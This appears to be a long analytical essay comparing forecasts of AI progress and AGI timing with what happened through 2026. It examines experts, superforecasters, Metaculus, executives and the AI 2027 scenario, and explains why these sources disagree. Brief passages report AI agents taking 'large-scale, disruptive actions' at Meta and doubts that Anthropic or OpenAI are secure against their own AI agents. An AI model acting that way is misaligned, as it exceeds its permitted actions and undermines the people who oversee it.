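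Bond prices suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't give a date for AGI or show whether investors expect it sooner. They also don't show whether investors or forecasters moved first. On average, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model release, possibly because some people had early access to the models. But Andrews and Farboodi measured each change in the Metaculus median over a window that also began 15 trading days before the release, so forecasters could have moved just as early.

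## Whose expectations came closer to what happened

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because people disagree about whether it already has. In September 2026, Greg Brockman thought OpenAI had already built it, while in spring of that year the median LEAP expert had expected it in 2050. But the same groups have made shorter-term predictions about benchmark scores, revenue and unsolved mathematics, and many of those have reached their target dates or come true years early.

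Todd published the broadest comparison in October 2026, covering the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The numbers strongly support his main point, that most people expected too little progress, but they support his ranking of the groups less clearly.

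### Benchmarks, revenue and use at work

Most of the forecasts in this table are medians from the LEAP panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
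| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Experts: 3.4. Public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The experts' forecasts were most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Its problems resemble ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on, according to Murphy and colleagues. Only 23% of their experts had a median forecast of 90% or more by 2030, but AI reached that level in 2026. In February of that year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cited the experts' forecasts as a sign of major progress to come. Seven months later, AI had exceeded their forecast for 2030 by 19 points.

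Todd had been more bullish than most, forecasting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but he was still more than three years late. He blames two mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more steps, while adding two points per step would give a forecast of only 10%.

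LEAP's panelists, who made their forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the experts' forecast for 2030. This miss is less significant than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

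Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. That beats the experts' forecast for 2026 of about two problems. But with so few problems, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the size of the miss means little.

The forecasts of METR's time horizon were out of date almost immediately. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two groups' medians. The experts' median of 3.4 hours had implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

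Superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on this question. That result doesn't fit Todd's ranking, and neither does the 2022 tournament, in which the two groups were about equally accurate on near-term questions. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress overall. AI kept beating forecasts in this period, so expecting slightly less progress put superforecasters behind, but the two groups' forecasts were much closer to each other than to what happened.

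The figures for AI use at work probably shouldn't count as an underestimate. LEAP's forecasters saw a baseline of 2% of working hours for November 2024, so their forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant a doubling. The economists behind that baseline later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Growth from 4.1% to 5.7% is about 40%. Forecasters may have expected too much growth and still forecast too low a figure, because they started from the wrong baseline.

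Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the annualised revenue (the current rate of income extended over a year) that superforecasters expected for December. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, and this was the only one of his forecasts that he thought might be too high.

### Mathematics problems expected in the 2050s

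The AI researchers who answered ESPAI also forecast narrower milestones. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and a year later they expected it in 2025. 80,000 Hours points out that AI could perhaps already do this in 2023 and definitely could by 2024. The five-year wait forecast in 2022 was therefore three or four years too long.

ESPAI's definition makes this worse because a task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. That can be well before anyone demonstrates it.

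Respondents to the 2016 survey did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with AI's abilities about six years later and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". AI had started writing high school essays but had not yet mastered laundry folding or the game *Angry Birds*. Researchers therefore aren't always too pessimistic, and their large errors seem to be mostly in language, code and mathematics since 2022.

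Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In 2022, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, five years earlier than they expected.

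ESPAI asked when AI would solve a much harder problem, a long-standing open one such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents in October 2023 thought this was 27 years away, or around 2050. Todd notes that by December 2024 researchers had moved the date slightly later, to about 2054. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months earlier.

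On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes as many as 10,000 AI agents working together at a cost of many millions of dollars. The researchers had expected to wait about 29 years for a solution, but it took 21 months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day.

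LEAP also asked its experts about Millennium Prize Problems in 2025, and its question was easier to satisfy because AI only had to "substantially assist". The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A 20% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, so they score 0.25 or better.

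A single miss on a 20% forecast could be bad luck, but AI solved a second Millennium problem less than three months after the first, in quite a different area of mathematics.

In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an open problem in geometry. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper containing the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". The same mathematician bet that AI would soon solve many more problems, and that it would be hard to dismiss them as easier than expected. This warning was available to the top forecasters who that summer gave a Millennium Prize Problem a 5% chance of being solved.

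Few people's forecasts were close. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". He credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting the breakthrough in July 2025, a forecast Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

### Executives' deadlines

Executives look much worse when their deadlines are scored as hits or misses. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had scored five of the 11 predictions it tracks, with one hit and four misses. Three of the misses were company leaders' claims about 2025.

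Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code he meant, but even at Anthropic the claim looks premature. Lifland and colleagues cite a staff survey from September 2025, when the six months ran out. Heavy users of the company's coding agent reported a median speed-up of 1.25 times in that survey. Seven months later, staff reported an average speed-up of about four times.

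There is a rough way to compare these numbers with Amodei's 90%. If AI does a share s of the work and takes up no human time, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

A speed-up of 1.25 times corresponds to AI doing 20% of the work, and a speed-up of four times corresponds to 75%. If AI did 90% of the work, the speed-up would be ten times. This comparison isn't a proper test of the claim, because AI can write most of the lines while people spend their time planning and checking. Staff probably also overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, the comparison fits Todd's view that leaders are right about what is coming but expect it somewhat too early.

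Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed more clearly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* put AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks at 30 minutes, meaning that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person that long. The best models could outperform almost everyone in a mathematics competition but could not reliably complete programming tasks that take an expert all day.

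Sam Altman's claim is harder to score. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger counts this as a miss, which is a little unfair because he gave no probability. Coding agents caught on, and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Personal-assistant agents struggled to get widespread use, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

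Replacing employees with agents was still difficult well after Altman's deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links his claim to an August 2026 report on Meta, which had abandoned a plan that included cutting some teams by 60%. The report also described agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

Todd rates company leaders as the most accurate group, even though they missed all three deadlines, because he looks at the distance between the forecast and the event. If something happens in mid-2026, an executive who said it would happen by the end of 2025 missed the deadline, and a researcher who said it would happen by 2035 was right, although the executive was off by six months and the researcher by about nine years. Measuring the distance seems fairer for judging who understood the pace of AI, but someone who had to plan around the executive's date might reasonably care more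 about the missed deadline.

The Ledger's 20% success rate is also weak evidence about executives in general, because the site aims to log "the loudest public predictions about AI" and is less likely to include a careful forecast that came true. The one correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and a person can sensibly take a bet at good odds without expecting to win.

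Geoffrey Hinton's prediction, the fourth miss, shows how the choice of evidence can decide a grade. In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The Ledger grades this on employment, and the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures show that the advice about training was bad, but they don't measure how well AI was reading scans in 2021.

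Success rates also depend on whether partly right predictions count as successes. The State of AI Report counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, as Lee notes. It counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if the prediction meets all of them. Its success rate is therefore 20%, the same as the Ledger's, but it would be 70% if partly right predictions counted.

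Some predictions can't be graded yet. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) put the world 18% of the way to the future described in Amodei's 2024 essay. That figure is an average of scores that the site describes as its own judgement. Amodei's health predictions were for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so a low score isn't evidence against them unless such AI has already arrived.

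Sceptics also make short-term predictions that fail, though trackers seem to give these less attention. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Jessica Taylor's 2023 guess that AI would probably still fail at some word puzzles that are easy for people. Taylor later marked it false and admitted to underestimating language models, especially reasoning models.

### How reality compares with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because its authors attached numbers and dates to a whole sequence of events. They have graded it twice by estimating how fast reality is moving through the scenario:

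pace = scenario time covered / real time elapsed

In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure alone, progress was roughly a third as fast as in the scenario.

The team behind AI 2027 first graded its predictions in February 2026 and estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

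The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their predictions. They averaged within categories first, and counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do with it. Their result for time horizons also depended on which version of their forecast they used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical model run that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they had published, which contained an error.

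By August the AI Futures Project estimated 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, because the group had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and progress on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench, had been slow. But newer evidence also supports a higher estimate. The scenario put the largest AI company's earnings at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

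The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. It predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and given top priority to acquiring computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. The authors also expected the leading company to be secure against sophisticated criminal hackers and its own employees, but they now doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI is secure against its own AI agents. They were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, since one analysis puts the gap at seven. Their biggest numerical error was in how much public attention they expected AI to get.

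At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. This makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, as Todd says, even though it predicted faster progress than has occurred. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave median dates later than 2027, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario. The dates for automated coding assume a constant pace, but the later stages of the scenario depend on AI speeding up its own development, which makes them much harder to predict than a benchmark score.

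### From short-term accuracy to AGI dates

It would be natural to conclude that the people with the earliest AGI dates understand AI best. The best test of this comes from a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
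|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

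This group predicted benchmark scores well, so Todd's headline claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is too sweeping. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy on next year's benchmark scores is therefore very little help in deciding whose AGI date to trust, at least within a group that already follows AI closely.

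Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. AI could beat human experts on RE-Bench and still be years from replacing them, because the benchmark's tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many people working at once.

The same forecasters did less well on other questions. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

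They also badly underestimated revenue, although they were among the most bullish people on AI. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year. Even from the corrected starting point of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times.

Despite high revenue, AI hasn't yet transformed the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. People who expected AI to remain economically minor through 2026 have therefore been more accurate about jobs than about mathematics. Some groups of workers may be exceptions. *The Wire* lists a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in the fields most affected by AI. That drop could be an early sign of larger effects, or it could partly reflect other causes.

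Todd's ranking also deserves somewhat less weight because he was assessing his own work. He published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he sits on the LEAP panel. He is open about his errors, but someone with that view can admit fairly comfortably to having been too cautious. He also wrote the earlier 80,000 Hours review that called company leaders the group most right about recent progress, so the two verdicts aren't independent.

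His timing also matters, since the 18 months he covered ended just after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems. A comparison made in February 2026 would have favored cautious forecasters more, because the *AI 2027* team then put progress at 65% of its scenario's pace and had spent most of the previous year moving its own AGI dates later.

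## Why the sources differ and how information travels between them

In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expected AGI roughly two decades before the LEAP experts' median of 2050, even though their threshold for AGI was harder to meet. Definitions probably can't explain a gap that large, but four other factors might. People inside the laboratories may know more, people who already expected AGI soon may cluster in certain groups, some speakers benefit from predicting particular dates, and some groups have followed recent progress much more closely than others.

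| Explanation | Who should move first | Who should be more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Laboratory staff, then people close to them | Insiders, mostly about the next year or two |
| Self-selection | No group in particular | Optimists when progress is fast, sceptics when it is slow |
| Incentives | Speakers whose interests have just changed | People with the least at stake |
| Attention | People who follow AI closely, soon after public news | The same people, until everyone else catches up |

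Several of these explanations could be true at once, and together they may still not explain everything. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Inside knowledge

Staff at AI laboratories use new models before the public does, and they use them heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People who work this way may notice a change in AI's abilities well before it shows up in a benchmark.

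This fits the accuracy record fairly well, since company leaders' forecasts of recent progress were close and only somewhat too early. It also fits the order of events in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published an estimate of its own acceleration in September and several prominent outsiders changed their forecast dates only in November, after METR's report.

The changes in forecasts during 2025 are harder to explain by inside knowledge. FutureSearch lists Dario Amodei, Metaculus forecasters and independent researchers among those who moved their AGI dates further into the future that year. If Anthropic's leaders had already foreseen the rapid progress of early 2026, he should have moved his date closer. Perhaps there was no sign of that progress yet, but in that case inside knowledge extends only a few months ahead. Inside knowledge also can't directly explain the gap of about two decades between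 the Metaculus and LEAP medians, because neither group consists of laboratory insiders.

### Self-selection

Anthropic writes in its statement of core views on AI safety that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, with effects that could begin "perhaps in the coming decade". People who found this view implausible presumably didn't apply to work there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes working at a grantmaking organisation for almost seven years before he joined the company. His team there investigated a set of hypotheses summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", so he had been thinking about early AGI for years before he could see anything inside Anthropic.

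If selection matters, groups should differ even when nobody has private evidence. Among the predictions made after 2000 that AI Impacts collected, people working on AGI gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did, though no company then had a secret model anywhere near AGI. The samples were small, but they suggest that selection can produce a gap of a decade or two.

Self-selection is much worse at explaining changes over time. Metaculus forecasters have always been self-selected, yet in 2020 they expected AGI about ten years later than researchers did, and by 2026 their median was far earlier than the LEAP experts'. New people may have joined the site, but its membership would have had to change enormously to produce that reversal without many forecasters changing their minds.

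Selection also makes it hard to give optimists credit for being right. People who always expect fast progress look perceptive whenever progress is fast, as it has been since 2024. Herbert Simon was similarly optimistic in 1965, and his twenty-year forecast failed.

### Incentives

Incentives can affect the dates executives give even when the executives are sincere. A company can promote and quote people whose sincere opinions suit it, and someone who owns shares may find the evidence for an early date slightly more convincing than it is. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now publicly traded and worth $1 trillion.

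Even employees who give away most of their shares want them to be worth a lot. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had.

If incentives bias forecasts, errors should lean in the profitable direction, and company leaders' missed deadlines do lean early. But people with nothing to sell should then give much later dates, and some don't. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and his group wants a pause in frontier AI development, yet his dates have been close to the executives'. He has an incentive too, because an alarming date helps an advocate get attention. Incentives could plausibly explain why executives are months or a few years too early, but they don't explain a gap of two decades well.

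### Attention

Most evidence about AI is public, but some people check it much more often than others. Somebody who tries every new model may revise a forecast within days, while a survey respondent may be relying on an impression from last year. This difference explains well why Metaculus forecasters revised their timelines before researchers did in 2022. It also fits Mowshowitz's complaint in November 2026 that many of the new revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously".

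Todd's forecasting errors suggest that two people can read the same news and still differ in how much weight they give the last 18 months relative to the last ten years. Todd followed AI closely but gave too little weight to the faster progress since 2024. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Members of the LEAP panel answer questions about AI every month, so they can hardly have missed what was happening, but their median forecast in spring 2026 was still 2050. If inattention alone caused the gap, regular exposure should have closed more of it.

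### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method in detail.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 11–23 August | 9–12 August |
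| Respondents | 10,980 | 1,334 |
| Sample | Morning Consult's opt-in online panel, weighted to match US adults | Internal poll across all departments, unweighted |
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (people who use AI at work) | 59% |

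The discovery question covered the hardest of eight tasks, the first of which was writing everyday emails. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way. Half the public sample answered questions about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from roughly half of the 10,980 people.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excludes these respondents. Counting them as people who don't expect a discovery by 2030 would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

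The percentages are shares of people, but they are easy to misread as probabilities. If every employee thought there was a 60% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, all of them might say they expected one, and the result would be 100%.

One possible explanation is that staff have seen more than the public. The two groups rated present AI similarly but disagreed about its future, as one would expect if staff knew what was coming next. Staff also reported far larger time savings. When Anthropic's economists put each person's answers into a model of the economy, median US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public's answers and 17.1% for the staff's. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to that difference, and staff form those beliefs at work every day.

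Selection could explain the same results just as easily. A company whose founders expected enormous effects within a decade will attract people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and polling them when they joined would probably have produced a high figure too. Selection is equally consistent with similar views of present AI, since optimists and sceptics often agree about what a model can do today.

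Part of the difference may instead arise because the 75% and the 28% refer to different kinds of work, and AI does software engineers' jobs unusually well. The discovery question avoids this problem because everyone judged the same task.

Asking the same employees when they join and a year later would help separate the two readings. If working at Anthropic teaches people something, their answers should move more than those of similar people elsewhere. Even then, they might have learned it from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than from the models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* account of how Amodei leads the staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly called "Dario Vision Quests".

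Morning Consult repeated the public survey with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes solution nine days before the second survey began, and the rise appears to reflect public attention to that announcement. However, singling out the largest of many changes exaggerates its significance, and implied growth barely moved, from 5.4% to 5.6%.

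### How inside knowledge gets out

Releasing a model is the most open way to share information about AI progress, because anyone can test the model, but the information arrives late. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If safety concerns delay releases further, outsiders will learn less about the frontier from them than they used to.

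An outside evaluator can examine unreleased models and report what it finds. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a lot of other non-public data, but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted something and whether it mattered. Anthropic redacted most of the report's key evidence on AI research speed. METR quotes the aim of the redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

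This motive is reasonable, but it creates a lasting problem because competitors could copy the details that forecasters would most like to know about why progress is speeding up. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

AP reported to general readers that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR had also said it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times. A reader who remembers only "twice" knows the estimate but not the evidence for it or how uncertain it is.

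Executives' remarks spread even faster, and outsiders have even less to check them against. Companies also publish their own research. Anthropic promised candid reporting when it announced its Institute, which has information that only builders of frontier systems have. Outsiders could not have produced the study of employment at Anthropic. But a company decides what to measure and which results to publish, however candid its researchers are.

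Reporters can get around that by talking to staff. Axios found that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. This reporting is valuable because no company would have put it in a press release. But the people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, and their fears about safety don't show when AGI will arrive.

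Information from former employees arrives more slowly. Vendrov published his recollections more than three years after the events, chose episodes that didn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and says he has very little idea what is happening at Anthropic now. He says the company has "many silos and secrets", so even current staff may know much less about its best models than outsiders would assume.

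### Counting the same evidence twice

Information from a laboratory can reach a reader several times in different forms. Journalists quote executives and forecasting platforms, forecasters read the quotations, and explainers average everybody's dates. Here is an invented case in which only two people have formed an opinion of their own:

| Source | Where the date comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
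| Executive | Has tried an unreleased model | 2028 |
| Forecasting platform | Would have said 2036, but moves halfway towards the executive | 2032 |
| Newspaper | Averages the executive and the platform | 2030 |
| Explainer | Averages all three | 2030 |

Averaging the two original opinions gives 2032. The explainer's 2030 gives the executive 75% of the weight, because his opinion also makes up half of the platform's date and three-quarters of the newspaper's. The original opinions were eight years apart, but the three published dates span only four years. If the executive's model disappoints and he changes his date to 2036, every date in the table becomes 2036.

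Double counting can distort confidence even more than it distorts dates. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then hears a report that is three times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. The correct calculation is

new odds = 3 × (1/4) = 3/4

which is a probability of 43%. If she hears the same report from three places and treats them as independent, she multiplies by three each time, gets odds of 27 to 4, and ends up at 87%.

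Large samples don't solve this. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, and they are all equally reliable individually, their average is only as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, Anthropic's 1,334 employees are worth about ten. Polling a million such people would still be worth about ten, because everyone would share the same source of error. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but the founding beliefs, the chief executive's memos and the shared models all make zero very unlikely.

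Something similar happens among forecasters. In August 2026 Lifland's group wrote in its quarterly update that its favourite new method was based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In November the group also drew on METR's estimate, which uses Anthropic's index, and extrapolated Anthropic's published graph of how many research tasks it had automated. It is sensible to look at all of these different measurements, but they largely describe one company, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support for those dates than it would be if they were independent.

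Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models are independent methods, and that their shared movement towards earlier dates therefore "strengthens the signal". The agreement does strengthen it somewhat, because the methods are different enough to make different mistakes, but the people behind them overlap. Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra both appear in RAND's acknowledgements, and Cotra wrote the best-known computing-power forecast for the same grantmaking organisation where Carlsmith worked. Large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the first drafting of the RAND review, which people then checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting institutions that are independent of the companies whose futures they predict, and the risk of counting the same people's views twice is a good argument for that.

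### When revisions are predictable

A consistent forecaster should expect its revisions to average zero, so FutureSearch's hunch about the direction of its next update was a warning sign.

But she may still know which direction is likelier. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and sees a 75% chance that the coming year will be dull and leave her at 20%. She also sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough that would take her to 60%. These average out:

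0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%

A forecaster can think her next revision will probably be downwards without being inconsistent, because the likely downward revision is smaller than the less likely upward one. She is making a mistake only if the possible revisions, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, don't average to zero.

Most published AGI dates have moved earlier since about 2020, but the size of the shift doesn't prove that forecasters had been reacting too slowly. Suppose a forecaster gave AGI by 2030 a 10% chance in 2020 and gives it 50% now. If her probabilities are sound, AGI arrives by 2030 in at least half of the cases in which she reaches 50%. It arrives in 10% of cases overall, so she can reach 50% in at most 20% of them. A rise with a one-in-five chance is somewhat unusual, but not unusual enough to show that she reacted too slowly.

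Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest slow reactions to new information much more strongly than a large total change does. If a forecaster moves from 10% to 50% in eight steps of five points, and each step is equally likely to go up or down, the chance of eight rises in a row is 1 in 256. The nearly continuous rise in one Metaculus question during the first half of 2022 is therefore better evidence of slow reactions than the total distance that AGI dates have moved. However, ten forecasters who all revise after the same METR report count as roughly one step in such a run.

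Gradual revisions can also be reasonable when a trend might not last. If the slower and faster trends were equally likely to continue in early 2025, Todd's forecasts halfway between them were about right on average. The faster trend continued, so he had to keep revising in the same direction, and that direction looks obvious only in hindsight.

The reversal of 2025 is the best evidence that forecasters do not always lag behind. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the Metaculus median moved from about 2031 to 2033. Part of that shift would have happened without any bad news, because a year without AGI should itself push the median later. If forecasters had given AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2025, ruling that year out would move their median to the date by which they had previously given it a 53% chance. Their cumulative probability was rising by about six points a year, so this accounts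 for roughly half a year of the two-year delay. The rest looks like a real change of opinion, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei also moved their forecasts later.

From 2020 to January 2025, the Metaculus median moved earlier by almost eight years per calendar year. Extrapolating that rate would have wrongly predicted that the median would reach the present by autumn 2025. Instead, it moved later, then earlier again, and in December 2026 it stood at April 2030, only about a year earlier than in January 2025.
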